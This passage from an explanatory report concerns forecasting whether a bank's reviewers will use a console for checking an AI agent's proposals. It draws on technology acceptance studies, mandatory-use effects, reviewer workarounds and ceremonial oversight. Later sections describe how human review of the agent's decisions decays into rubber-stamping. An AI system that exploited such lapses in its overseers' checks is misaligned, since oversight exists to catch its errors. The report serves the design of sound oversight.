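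The students rated output quality 4.16 out of 5 on average, but two of their thirteen substantive comments were about inaccurate or unreliable results. The bank should therefore leave a space for comments in its survey. If its reviewers' ratings all reflect one general attitude, a comment that payslips take too long to load would be a better guide to what needs fixing than the difference between two averages.

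### How the measure of use changes the result

Questionnaires can inflate correlations even when the statements have nothing in common. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question. Others try to be consistent, so after saying that the console is useful, they feel they should also say that they use it. The result is common method variance, the correlation that arises from measuring two things in the same way.

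A hypothetical calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose habits of answering account for 40 percent of the variance in reviewers' questionnaire answers, and their real opinions and use account for the other 60 percent. Suppose also that reviewers' real opinions of the console correlate only 0.2 with their real use of it. If the bank measures both by questionnaire, the correlation will be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52. If it measures use with a perfectly accurate log instead, the habits affect only the measure of opinion, and the correlation falls to √0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.15.

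Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, found a gap of roughly this size in published research. They collected 75 data sets from studies up to 2004 that reported a correlation between perceived usefulness and use. The studies all measured usefulness by asking people how much they agreed with a set of statements, but measured use in different ways.

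| How the study measured use | Example | Data sets | Mean correlation with usefulness | Variance in use explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree-disagree scale | Agreement with "I use the system regularly" | 13 | 0.59 | 35 percent |
| Frequency scale | How often, from "not at all" to "very often" | 31 | 0.42 | 18 percent |
| Reported amount | Hours of use last week | 18 | 0.29 | 8 percent |
| System log | Time recorded by the computer | At most 12 | 0.16 | 3 percent |

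The more the measure of use resembled the measure of usefulness, the higher the correlation. Each step in the table was statistically significant, and the way a study measured use explained 56 percent of the differences between the studies' correlations. Whether the respondents were students, and which usefulness scale they answered, together explained only about 7 percent. (A few studies mixed frequency scales with reported amounts. Their average was 0.38, between the averages for the two methods.)

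The last row is the relevant one for forecasting recorded use, but it has the least evidence behind it. Its mean comes from at most a dozen data sets, so a few more studies could shift it noticeably. The rest of the pattern doesn't depend on that row, because Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without the logs and still found that correlations were higher when the measures were more similar.

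They also tried to estimate the correlation without any common method variance by fitting a line through the results and extending it. They got between 0.15 and 0.20, or 0.01 after adjusting for differences between the studies. The evidence is too weak to conclude from the second figure that perceived usefulness has practically no relationship with use, because the line treats a ranking of four methods as a measured quantity.

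Several other things could explain part of the fall. Logs usually cover weeks or months, whereas a questionnaire captures one moment, and only three of the 75 data sets took their measurements at different times. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate the two. They also compared different studies, so those using logs may have covered different kinds of system.

A more basic problem is that the four methods may not measure the same thing. An accountant who relies on a program for ten vital minutes a day could truthfully agree that she uses it regularly, yet be among the lightest users in the log. Some of the difference between 0.59 and 0.16 may therefore reflect the difference between relying on a system and spending time on it. Logs also contain errors, such as sessions left open over lunch. If such errors made up half of the variance in the logs, the correlation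 with true use would be 0.16 / √0.5, or about 0.23, which is still far below the correlation found with questionnaires.

Researchers disagree about how much common method variance matters. In 2006, Malhotra and colleagues concluded that the bias it causes in information systems research was not substantial. They relied on a statistical correction applied within individual studies. Sharma and colleagues, writing partly in response, object that nobody has established whether such corrections work. They make the same objection to the test Pyae used, which checks how much variance a single factor explains.

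The invented bank can avoid most of this argument because the console keeps a log. It still needs to be careful with older evidence, including Davis's correlation of 0.63 between usefulness and self-reported use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, which compared beliefs about an e-mail system with actual use 15 weeks later, concluded that self-reported use may not be an appropriate substitute for actual use. Where the bank has to ask reviewers what they did, for example about checks made outside the console, it should ask for a number, such as how many of their last ten cases they checked by phone. Sharma and colleagues recommend such questions because the answers are less open to the bias than rating scales and easier to obtain than logs.

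### From intention to behaviour

Defenders of TAM can reply that a weak correlation between perceived usefulness and logged use is not very surprising. In the theory, perceived usefulness affects use mainly through intention, so intention should predict use better.

The most direct evidence partly supports forecasting use from survey answers. *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 79 studies and counted how often tests found a significant relationship with actual use. Intention was significantly related to use more often than usefulness or ease of use was. For usefulness, the share of tests that found a significant relationship fell from 0.78 to 0.53 when studies measured use objectively.

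Counting successes is crude because a test can fail when the relationship is weak or when the study is small. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 30 people has about a 36 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result, while a study of 200 is almost certain to produce one. The studies with objective measures may have been smaller, since logs are harder to get, and this could explain some of the fall to 0.53. But Sharma and colleagues compared the correlations themselves and also found a fall, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

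Keung, Jeffery and Kitchenham (2004), in *The Challenge of Introducing a New Software Cost Estimation Technology*, studied a small software company that was introducing a tool for estimating project costs. TAM predicted that staff would adopt the tool, but a year later nobody was using it.

One company's experience isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it is an example of a failure that can't be detected with a correlation. If everyone rates a tool highly and nobody uses it, use doesn't vary, so the correlation can't be calculated. Rollouts that failed completely will therefore tend to be missing from a literature made up of correlations.

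The defenders' best evidence comes from the original UTAUT tests, where intention and facilitating conditions explained 36 to 39 percent of the variance in logged time. By contrast, usefulness explains about 3 percent of the variance in logged use in the data sets that Sharma and colleagues collected.

Both results could be true. If usefulness affects use only through intention, its correlation with use equals its correlation with intention multiplied by intention's correlation with use. Blut and colleagues estimate the correlation between usefulness and intention at 0.64. If intention correlates 0.6 with logged use, which is about the most that the UTAUT results allow, then usefulness should correlate 0.38 with logged use. If intention correlates only 0.25 with logged use, that figure falls to 0.16, the average in the log-based studies. The results may differ simply because people in the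 UTAUT organisations were more likely to do what they intended.

Other research gives the bank no reason to assume it is such a place. *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, a meta-analysis, notes that some studies found an effect of intention on use and others found none. It proposes that the results differ partly because the studies' designs did, including the kind of respondents, the technology, the region and how voluntary the use was. The bank will probably forecast use better from intention than from usefulness, but it can't look up how much better.

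### What a correlation means for 200 reviewers

The difference between 0.16 and 0.59 is easier to judge in numbers of people. Suppose the invented bank ranks its reviewers by how useful they think the console is, and ranks them again after launch by the share of case files they open. If the two measures are jointly normally distributed, meaning that together they form a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance that a reviewer above the median on usefulness is also above the median on use is

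1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Two normally distributed scores with correlation r behave like the shadows that one random point casts on two lines, where the cosine of the angle θ between the lines is r. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Both shadows are above average for directions within an angle of π − θ, out of a full circle of 2π, so a share (π − θ)/2π of all reviewers are above the median on both measures. Half of all reviewers are above the median on usefulness, so the share among them is twice that, or 1 − θ/π, which is another way of writing the formula.

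When r is 0.16, arcsin(r) is about 0.161, and dividing by π gives 0.051. Adding 0.5 gives a chance of about 55 percent. When r is 0.59, the chance is about 70 percent. A coin toss would give 50 percent. If the log-based studies are the right guide, about 55 of the 100 reviewers who rate the console most useful would be among the heavier users.

*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* found a correlation of 0.35 between students' first intentions and their later use, which gives a chance of 61 percent. This may be a fair guess for a good questionnaire given before launch, although those students reported their own use.

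Now suppose the bank has the money to give 40 reviewers extra training, and picks the 40 with the lowest usefulness scores, hoping to reach the 40 who will open the fewest files. Picking names at random would reach, on average, 8 of those who will open the fewest files. Picking by survey score would reach about 11 with a correlation of 0.16, and about 20 with 0.59. With a correlation of 0.16, the survey would hardly be worth using for this purpose, especially as the bank could identify most of the 40 from the log after a few weeks.

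These calculations depend on the bell curve. In practice, many reviewers might open nearly every file and others hardly any, which would change the percentages somewhat. The bank's own correlation may be higher than 0.16, because its reworded statements are about catching errors and opening files, while the studies in the meta-analysis mostly compared general usefulness with general use. This possibility is a reason to test the questionnaire, but the bank shouldn't assume a higher correlation until it has done so.

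Even the test could be inconclusive. If the true correlation is 0.16 and all 200 reviewers take part, the bank has only about a 62 percent chance of a statistically significant result. A manager would be reading too much into the result by concluding that the survey is worthless if the relationship is not significant, or that it can predict individual reviewers' use if it is.

### Who will use it more, and how many will use it

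Correlations don't show how many case files reviewers will open, which is probably what the head of operations would ask first. For example, three reviewers at each of two banks might rate the console's usefulness at 3, 5 and 7. At the first bank they go on to open 10, 20 and 30 percent of their case files, and at the second they open 70, 80 and 90 percent. The correlation between ratings and use is a perfect 1 at both banks, but the average reviewer opens 20 percent of the files at the first and 80 percent at the second.

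Calculating a correlation involves subtracting the average from each set of scores, so anything that makes everyone use a tool more or less, such as a slow document viewer or a heavy workload, disappears from the result. A correlation therefore helps predict who will use a tool more than their colleagues, but not the overall level of use.

An equation for forecasting has the same gap. It might take the form

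share of files opened = a + b × usefulness score,

where b says how much use rises with each extra point of usefulness and a sets the general level. The bank could borrow a rough value of b from other studies if it knew how much use varied between people. But a depends on the average level of use, which is the very thing the bank wants to forecast. An average usefulness score of 5.6 out of 7 is 80 percent of the maximum, but this doesn't mean that 80 percent of reviewers will use the console or that they will open 80 percent of the files.

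Asking people for an amount helps because the answer is at least in the right units. The bank asks each reviewer how many case files she expects to open for the next 50 proposals. Suppose the average answer is 42, or 84 percent. People often do less than they expect, so the bank needs to know how far its staff usually fall short. It can find out only by comparing what staff expected to do in the past with logs of what they did. The table shows three invented rollouts of other tools at the same bank.

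| Earlier tool (invented) | Share of cases staff expected to check | Share they checked in the first month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud alert queue | 80 percent | 52 percent | 0.65 |
| Identity document viewer | 90 percent | 63 percent | 0.70 |
| Complaints register | 60 percent | 45 percent | 0.75 |

In the three earlier rollouts, staff did on average 70 percent of what they had expected to. Applying that ratio to the console gives a forecast of 0.70 × 84, or about 59 percent of case files. This is close to the 61 percent in the invented first month, but the bank would be wrong to expect such accuracy. With only three rollouts, a 95 percent prediction interval for the next ratio runs from about 0.45 to 0.95, so the forecast runs from about 38 to 80 percent. Ten rollouts with the same spread would narrow that to about 49 to 69 percent.

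The calculation also assumes that the console resembles the earlier tools. If those tools mostly helped staff with their own work, the console will probably have a lower ratio, because it benefits someone else. The bank should include every earlier rollout it can find, including the failures. Leaving out a tool that nobody used after the first week would make the average ratio too high.

Few employers are likely to have this kind of record, since it requires a survey before launch and a log afterwards, with questions that match. A bank without one can still survey its reviewers, but it should treat the results as a ranking and not announce an adoption rate. It can also start keeping a record now to use in its next forecast.

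### Running the survey so that it can forecast

The bank can improve its chances of an accurate forecast by surveying staff after they have used the tool for some time. In the 1989 study, students predicted their own use much better after a term with the word processor than after an hour. Partly they were reporting habits they already had, but people also learn things from using software that they can't learn from a description, such as how long a file takes to open when twenty others are waiting.

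Reviewers should therefore try the console before they answer the survey, and the trial should include the tedious parts. The invented bank could give everyone a training copy with a realistic time limit and 20 past cases, including some with contradictory records or payslips that load slowly. After an hour with five easy cases, reviewers' answers would mostly reflect how pleasant the demonstration was. Asking later improves the forecast but leaves less time to act on it. If the bank asks after the trial but a month or two before the launch, it still has time to fix the document viewer.

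Separating the surveys in time deals with a different problem. If reviewers rate the console's usefulness and state their intentions within the same ten minutes, their mood that morning affects both answers and can inflate the correlation between them. The bank could ask about beliefs the day after the trial and about intentions two weeks later. The correlation will probably be lower, but it should be more accurate. Few of the older data sets separated their measurements in time, so they don't show how much of the inflation this removes. It won't remove the effect of lasting habits, such as always ticking the middle of the scale.

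The bank should measure use from the log, and decide before launch which entries count and over which weeks. Otherwise someone will be tempted to pick whichever measure gives the best correlation. Use in the first two weeks may be unusual, because people are still learning and know that managers are watching. The share of files opened in the second and third months is probably a better guide to lasting use.

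Linking a reviewer's answers to her log records requires her consent, which means little if she thinks refusing will count against her. The outside researcher who keeps the list of names could also collect the consent forms, so that managers never learn who refused. The bank would lose little precision if only 150 of the 200 reviewers agreed. For a correlation of 0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.44, compared with 0.17 to 0.42 if everybody agreed.

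Bias is a greater worry, because reviewers who skip the files have more reason to refuse. The researcher can check for this without linking anyone's answers by comparing the average share of files opened by the 150 volunteers with the average for all 200 staff. If the volunteers open 70 percent of files and the whole staff opens 61 percent, the other 50 open about 34 percent, and the correlation among the volunteers may not hold for them.

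The bank should then test its equation on people whose data it did not use to fit it. It could fit the equation to 75 of the volunteers, forecast recorded use for the other 75, and compare the errors with those from guessing the average for everyone. If the equation's errors are only slightly smaller, a high R² among the people it was fitted to is not a good reason to use it.

A short pilot would forecast the overall level of use better than any of these methods. Suppose 50 randomly chosen reviewers use the real console for a month and open 58 percent of their case files on average, with a standard deviation between reviewers of 25 percentage points. The margin of error for the whole staff would be about 7 points either way, so the bank could expect a rate between 51 and 65 percent if conditions stayed the same, compared with 38 to 80 percent from the calibrated survey. The survey would still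 be worth running alongside the pilot, because the log can show how many files reviewers leave unopened but not whether they lacked the time, couldn't find the payslip or saw no point in looking.

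## Forecasting use when the tool is mandatory

The invented bank doesn't need a survey to forecast that reviewers will log in to the console, because the agent's proposals wait until they do. Most oversight tools give their users equally little choice, but acceptance models assume that people can choose whether to use a tool. When staff can't decline, the bank has to work out what, if anything, their beliefs and intentions still predict.

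### Intention still predicted time on the system

The best evidence that the models still work when use is mandatory comes from the 2003 UTAUT study. Two of its first four workplaces required staff to use the new system. In banking, 58 analysts had to evaluate accounts with the portfolio analyser, and in public administration, 38 accountants had to keep the books with the accounting system. The 119 people at the other two workplaces were free to choose. Staff recognised the difference, rating the mandatory systems at about 1.5 and the optional ones at about 6.5 on a scale from 1 (not voluntary) to 7 (completely voluntary).

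Venkatesh and colleagues used each questionnaire to predict how long people would use the system in the following period. The predictors were intention to use the system and perceived behavioural control, which is a person's sense of having the means to use it.

| Period of use | Variance in logged time explained, voluntary | Mandatory | Path coefficient for intention, voluntary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
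| Training to one month | 37 percent | 35 percent | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| One to three months | 36 percent | 37 percent | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Three to six months | 39 percent | 39 percent | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The mandate made almost no difference to the correlation. With samples of this size, a correlation near 0.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.7, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it shows no sign that the correlation fell sharply. Perceived behavioural control contributed detectably only in the last period, with coefficients of 0.17 and 0.20. The invented bank should therefore ask about time and support again once reviewers have used the console for a few months.

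The published averages show that people who had to use a system still differed in whether they intended to. Across all four workplaces, the average intention just after training was 4.07 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.44. If everyone under a mandate had answered 7, the 119 people not under a mandate would have needed an average of about 1.7 to bring the overall figure down to 4.07, and the standard deviation would have been at least 2.6. With a standard deviation of 1.44, the average among people under a mandate can't have been higher than about 5.7. Some of them evidently used the intention statements to express how much they would use the system, or how willingly.

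Workload could explain part of the result. An analyst with forty accounts will expect to use the portfolio analyser more than one with ten, and she will do so whatever she thinks of it. The logs recorded only time, so they can't show whether the analysts who spent the most time using the system evaluated accounts any better.

### Social pressure works early

The mandate did change the effect of social influence. In the voluntary workplaces, none of the older models' measures of social influence had a detectable effect on intention at any point. In the mandatory workplaces, the path coefficients for these measures were between 0.18 and 0.25 just after training, but had fallen to between 0.02 and 0.05 by three months. The effect was already gone after one month in TAM2, but not in the other models.

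TAM2's own tests had produced the same pattern. *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* covered two workplaces where use was voluntary and two where it was mandatory. Subjective norm directly affected intention only where use was mandatory, and only while people had little experience of the system. The explanation is that people comply with others who can reward or punish them. Where nobody can do that, other people's opinions affect intention only by changing what a person believes about the system or by making its use a source of status.

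Karahanna et al. (1999) found a similar shift in one organisation that was adopting Windows. Intention depended only on normative pressure among potential adopters and only on attitude among existing users.

A team leader's wishes may therefore matter a good deal in the console's first weeks. The bank should give those early answers less weight when forecasting behaviour in the second and third months. But the team leader's influence may not fade as much here. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that as people gain experience, they base their intentions on practical grounds instead of the opinions of others. An accountant finds out within weeks whether an accounting system helps her, but a reviewer who comes across one faulty proposal a month, and may never hear whether she was right to stop it, learns much more slowly. She might rely on her team leader's opinion for longer, or drift into doing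 whatever is quickest.

### Beliefs count differently

*Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) studied a mandated technology in the banking industry, the closest published setting to the invented bank. It found that, as expected, the usual relationships in acceptance models changed when people had no choice. A bank that copies its coefficients from studies of optional software therefore risks an inaccurate forecast.

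Wu and Lederer (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Role of Environment-Based Voluntariness in Information Technology Acceptance*, combined 71 studies to examine how much choice the setting gives people, as distinct from how free each user feels. This environment-based voluntariness altered the effects of usefulness and ease of use on intention, but not the effect of ease of use on usefulness. Wu and Lederer had also expected it to alter the effects of both beliefs on use, but it altered neither. They suggest that the sample of studies may have been too small, that other factors may have interfered, or that earlier researchers may have measured use badly. The last explanation is plausible, because correlations with use depend heavily on whether the data come from logs or questionnaires.

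*Technology Acceptance* (Sevim, 2015), a master's thesis that combined 84 studies, also found that the effect of usefulness on intention differed between voluntary and mandatory users. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, so this is weak support.

The UTAUT data on intention fit this picture better than the nearly identical figures for logged time do. Just after training, the path coefficient from attitude to intention in the theory of reasoned action was 0.55 for voluntary systems and 0.27 for mandatory ones, and the coefficient for usefulness in TAM2 was 0.55 and 0.42. By three months the gaps had nearly closed, at 0.43 and 0.40 for attitude and 0.61 and 0.60 for usefulness. Each coefficient could be off by nearly 0.2 through chance alone, but it makes sense that people who have just learned that they must use a system base their intentions less on whether they like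 it.

These studies agree reasonably well that a mandate changes how people form an intention, but they offer little evidence that it changes what happens once the intention is formed. They disagree about social influence. In *Factors Influencing the Acceptance of Healthcare Information Technologies*, Chong, Blut and Zheng combined 214 samples with 83,619 users in 33 countries. Two coders judged from each study's description whether use was voluntary. Norms mattered more when use was voluntary, the opposite of the UTAUT result, and so did effort expectancy, facilitating conditions, self-efficacy and anxiety. Chong and colleagues had predicted that performance expectancy would matter more when use was mandatory, but they don't report a difference for it.

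Part of the conflict may come from the statistics. Chong and colleagues compared correlations, which include indirect effects, while the UTAUT result is about path coefficients, which hold the other predictors constant. An invented example shows that both results can be true:

- In a voluntary workplace, colleagues' opinions affect intention only by making the tool seem useful. Norms correlate 0.5 with usefulness, and usefulness has a path coefficient of 0.6 to intention. Norms then correlate 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, with intention, although their own path coefficient is zero.
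- In a mandatory workplace, norms have a direct path coefficient of 0.2 but correlate only 0.1 with usefulness, whose path coefficient is 0.5. The correlation between norms and intention is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25.

The correlation is higher in the voluntary workplace, but there is a direct effect only in the mandatory one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chong and colleagues also found a difference for effort expectancy, while the UTAUT workplaces showed almost none just after training (0.22 and 0.21 for ease of use in TAM2). Health care may also be unusual. Chong and colleagues point out that doctors have a lot of autonomy, so a hospital's mandate may bind them less than an employer's order binds an accountant.

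The bank should estimate its own coefficients from people under its mandate. It can expect usefulness to matter in any case, but has no good basis for deciding in advance how much weight to give ease of use or social influence.

### When everyone has to do the same thing

A mandate can also weaken a forecast for a purely statistical reason, which is that it reduces the variation in people's use. This is called restricted range. If every reviewer makes exactly 50 decisions a month because the queue assigns that many, no belief can correlate with the number of decisions.

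The same logic applies to less extreme cases. Suppose the bank first makes opening case files optional, and the number opened per month has a standard deviation of 10 across reviewers. Stated intention has a standard deviation of 1 point and correlates 0.60 with files opened. On average, intention is 0.06 points higher for each extra file (0.60 × 1/10). Answers also vary around this average for other reasons, such as mood and different ideas of what a 5 means, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.60²), or 0.8 points.

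Now the bank orders everyone to open nearly all files, and the standard deviation falls from 10 to 3. Differences in files opened now account for a spread of only 3 × 0.06, or 0.18 points, in the answers. The scatter is still 0.8 points, which makes the total spread √(0.18² + 0.8²), or 0.82 points. The correlation falls to 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. In general,

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where r is the old correlation, r′ is the new one and u is the new spread of use as a share of the old. Variance explained falls from 36 percent to about 5 percent, even though the questionnaire is exactly as good as before.

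The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the mandate doesn't change its slope, and that the scatter stays the same size. These are strong assumptions, because an order changes what people do and may also change what they say. If the order moved every reviewer 70 percent of the way towards the same number of files and left their intentions unchanged, the spread of use would again fall to 30 percent. But the reviewers would keep their exact relative positions, so the correlation would stay at 0.60. The correlation falls when the scatter doesn't shrink along with the differences the bank wants to predict.

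The correlation can also fall when use remains almost as varied as before. The original spread of 10 files combines a spread of 6 due to intention with a spread of 8 due to other causes, such as holidays and slow payslips (√(6² + 8²) = 10). If the mandate cuts the spread due to intention to 30 percent of its original size, or 1.8 files, and leaves the rest unchanged, the total spread falls only to 8.2 files, but the correlation again drops to 0.22.

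The UTAUT workplaces showed no such fall, probably because their mandates required people to use the system but didn't set how long they used it. Two accountants who must keep the books in the same program can differ by many hours of use a month. Under the formula, the fall from 0.61 to 0.58 in the first row of the table would mean that the mandatory workplaces had about 92 percent of the spread in the voluntary ones. This is only a rough illustration of how little restriction there may have been, because the workplaces used different systems.

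At the invented bank, how much the mandate limits differences between reviewers depends on which kind of use is measured. Nearly everyone logs in, and the queue sets the number of decisions, so forecasting either would not help tell reviewers apart. Reviewers can still differ widely in how many case files they open. If the developers disable the approval button until the file is open, that difference will disappear too, and reviewers will differ only in how carefully they read and how well they decide.

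### How much freedom reviewers have

Use of a tool can be mandatory in three senses. Research on voluntariness distinguishes the freedom an organisation intends people to have, the freedom they perceive and the freedom they can exercise in practice. Researchers have paid the least attention to the third. The ratings of 1.5 and 6.5 in the UTAUT study measured perceptions, so they show that staff believed they had to use the system, but not that they were unable to avoid it.

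The three can differ for every step of a reviewer's work, as in this invented assessment of the bank's console.

| Step | Freedom the bank intends | Freedom reviewers perceive | Freedom they have in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every proposal | None | None | None, because the proposal waits |
| Make the decision personally | None | None | Some, because a colleague can use an open session |
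| Open the case file first | None | Some | Complete, because the approval button works without it |
| Stop a doubtful proposal | Complete | Little, because team leaders complain about delays | Complete, apart from a longer form |

The bank can expect acceptance measures to be most useful for the third step, where reviewers have a real choice. At the fourth step, reviewers may stop too few proposals because they think they have less freedom than the bank has given them. A clear statement from team leaders about that freedom might help, but a stricter rule wouldn't.

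For the last column, the bank should run a test rather than rely on a survey. It could ask two reviewers to clear 50 proposals on a training copy of the console as fast as they can, reading as little as possible, and then write down how they did it. This would take an afternoon. If they can finish in five minutes, the requirement to check exists only in the training manual, and the forecast should treat checking as voluntary.

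### Four responses to a mandate

People who can't refuse a system can still respond to it in very different ways. A large hospital in the southeastern United States introduced an electronic system for ordering tests and medicines in 2003, then made it compulsory and abolished paper order forms in 2006. Researchers interviewed 42 physicians there between 2003 and 2011, five of them twice, and classified their responses as engaged, compliant, reluctant or deviant.

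They explained the types by whether people see a new system as mainly an opportunity or a threat, and by how much control people think they have. People may feel in control because they are good at using the system or because they can influence how it is introduced. The last column below applies the types to the invented bank.

| Response | Sees the system as | Control | What a reviewer might do |
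|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | An opportunity | High | Notices that the agent keeps misreading overtime pay and tells the engineers |
| Compliant | An opportunity | Low | Follows the steps from the training but can't investigate an unusual case |
| Reluctant | A threat | Low | Checks only as much as her team leader would notice |
| Deviant | A threat | High | Has a junior colleague clear the queue under his name |

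Each of these four reviewers would have 50 decisions a month in the log. Similarly, one emergency physician at the hospital said that he entered only about a tenth of his data himself. He wrote his notes in the paper chart, and clerks typed them in under his name. A count of entries under each name would have made him look like an ordinary user.

The interviews fitted the explanation closely. The researchers classed 23 of the 47 as engaged, and in all 23 the physician saw the system as an opportunity. All 11 reluctant physicians saw it as a threat, and ten of them felt they had little control. But the same researchers proposed the theory and judged both causes and responses from the same transcripts, which would tend to make the fit look better than it is. They also sought out physicians with different opinions, so the numbers don't show how common each response is.

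They found only one deviant response, and they later learned that many of the strongest opponents had retired or moved to other hospitals. Any survey taken after a mandate has this weakness, because the people who couldn't bear the system have already left. The bank can reduce it by surveying everyone before launch and then checking whether those who leave or transfer had answered differently from those who stay.

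The types call for different remedies. More training should help a compliant reviewer, who wants to check properly but doesn't know how. It would do little for a reluctant one who thinks the console exists to put her name on the agent's mistakes. Closing a loophole takes control away from a deviant reviewer, who may then become reluctant instead. Of the five physicians who were interviewed twice, one changed in this way. Closing the loophole would make the bank's log look better, but the reviewer might be no more inclined to read the file.

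### Asking people who can't say no

The bank's questionnaire already covers much of the opportunity (catching errors) and part of the threat (blame and being recorded). It needs a few more statements about threat and control:

- The console takes away decisions that I should make myself.
- I know what to do with a proposal that the training didn't cover.
- If the console gets in the way of my work, I can get it changed.
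- Someone would notice within a week if I stopped opening case files.

The last statement is about perceived freedom, and the bank can compare the answers with the results of its test of the training copy. It should score opportunity and threat separately, because several of the physicians saw the system as both. The forecast should use the scores themselves instead of sorting reviewers into four boxes. Two reviewers who score 3.9 and 4.1 for threat are practically the same, but a cut-off at 4 would put them in different boxes.

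Workarounds are harder to ask about because a reviewer who admits to one is admitting that she broke a rule. To protect reviewers, the survey can have each one toss a coin in private before answering whether she approved any proposal last month without opening a required file. She answers "yes" if the coin lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell from a "yes" whether she broke the rule.

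The bank can still estimate the total. Among 200 reviewers, about 100 will answer "yes" because of the coin. If 122 say "yes", about 22 of the other 100 did so truthfully, which suggests that 22 percent of all reviewers skipped a required file. Protecting privacy this way widens the margin of error to about 14 percentage points either way. The method also fails if reviewers don't trust it and answer "no" after tossing heads. Because it hides individual answers, it can measure how common a workaround is but can't help predict who will use one.

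### Choosing an outcome that can still vary

When use is mandatory, the bank has to forecast something else. Attitude is the easiest candidate, because an employer can order staff to use a console but not to like it. *Organisational influences on attitudes in mandatory system use environments* (Ward, Brown and Massey, 2005) studied users' attitudes and how management might influence them. Satisfaction is similar, and both are worth forecasting if the bank is worried about complaints or experienced reviewers leaving. As with intentions, the bank should measure attitude and satisfaction in a later survey than the one that measures beliefs.

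Neither is a good substitute for oversight. A reviewer may be satisfied with the console because it lets her clear her queue quickly, while one who checks every payslip may be tired of it. If the bank rewarded team leaders for satisfaction scores, they could raise those scores by asking reviewers to check less.

Workarounds are closer to what the bank wants to know, and the log records some of them. It can show approvals made while the case file was closed, long runs of decisions a few seconds apart, and decisions entered under the name of someone who was on holiday. As with its other log measures, the bank should define these before launch. It should also find out why people use a workaround before treating it as resistance. If half the reviewers keep a private spreadsheet of payslip figures, the console's document viewer may be too slow.

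The most important outcome is review quality, meaning how many faulty proposals reviewers stop and how many sound ones they let through. It can vary as much under a mandate as without one. But six faulty proposals per reviewer in half a year are too few to forecast each reviewer's quality. Suppose reviewers' true catch rates average 55 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance would then account for about 62 percent of the variance in their observed catch rates, and a true correlation of 0.30 between survey scores and catch rates would appear as about 0.18.

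The share of case files opened doesn't have this problem, because each reviewer handles about 300 proposals in the same half-year. That makes it the better outcome to forecast for individuals, as long as the console lets reviewers skip the file. The bank should test that forecast in a pilot with the same rules as the launch, since an optional trial would mostly show what reviewers do when they don't have to use the tool. The bank can compare catch rates by team. A team of twenty sees about 120 faulty proposals in half a year, which is enough to estimate its catch rate to within about 9 percentage points if the bank can find out which proposals were faulty.

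## Telling real oversight from use for show

The hypothetical bank could correctly forecast that its reviewers will open most case files and still get no oversight, because a reviewer can open a file, glance at it and click "approve". Use of a mandatory tool can become ceremonial without anyone planning it.

### Adopting a structure for appearances

In their classic paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, rules and procedures because regulators, customers and other organisations expect to see them. A factory with a safety committee looks responsible, which helps it win contracts whether or not the committee prevents any accidents.

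Meyer and Rowan argued that when the expected structure gets in the way of the work, organisations often "decouple" the two, so that the structure stays on the organisation chart while people go on working as before. Managers then have a reason to keep the structure's goals vague and avoid inspecting its results, since an inspection might expose the gap between the structure and the work. This can happen without anyone lying, and many of the people involved may sincerely believe in the structure.

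At the invented bank, the board wants to tell customers and regulators that a person reviews every decision, and the head of operations wants the queue cleared. Fast approvals satisfy both. A test of how many faults reviewers catch could easily make the monthly report look worse, so nobody asks for one. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that such a bank will count log-ins, decisions and completed training courses, which nearly always look good.

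The 1977 paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how common decoupling is. The argument is also easy to apply too broadly, because almost any gap between a rule and everyday practice can look like ceremony in hindsight.

### How reviewers stop checking

Suppose the console has been running for a year and the engineers have fixed the agent's most common faults. Only one proposal in 500 is now faulty, down from one in 50 at launch. A reviewer who decides 50 proposals a month will come across a fault about once every ten months. She learns that opening the payslip almost never changes her decision.

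People also miss rare things when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a payslip is a different task, but faults at the bank are five times rarer than the tools were in that second case.

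False alarms make this worse. Suppose the console puts a red banner on 500 proposals a month, including 10 of the 20 faulty ones. Only 2 percent of the banners are then correct. A typical reviewer sees two or three banners a month but a correct one only every 20 months, so she has good reason to ignore them.

Time targets can make proper checking impossible. If the bank expects 40 decisions an hour, reviewers have 90 seconds for each one. If a case file takes three minutes to read, even conscientious reviewers can read at most half of the files. Approving is the easy default, so reviewers who are short of time will tend to approve.

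Reviewers who skim could still give a console high scores in an acceptance survey, because it takes little of their time, they find it easy, and they know their team leader wants them to use it. A well-designed console would also get high scores, so they aren't a bad sign in themselves.

### Drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with people dismissing warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and interrupts her with an alert if it finds a problem. She can change the order or override the alert.

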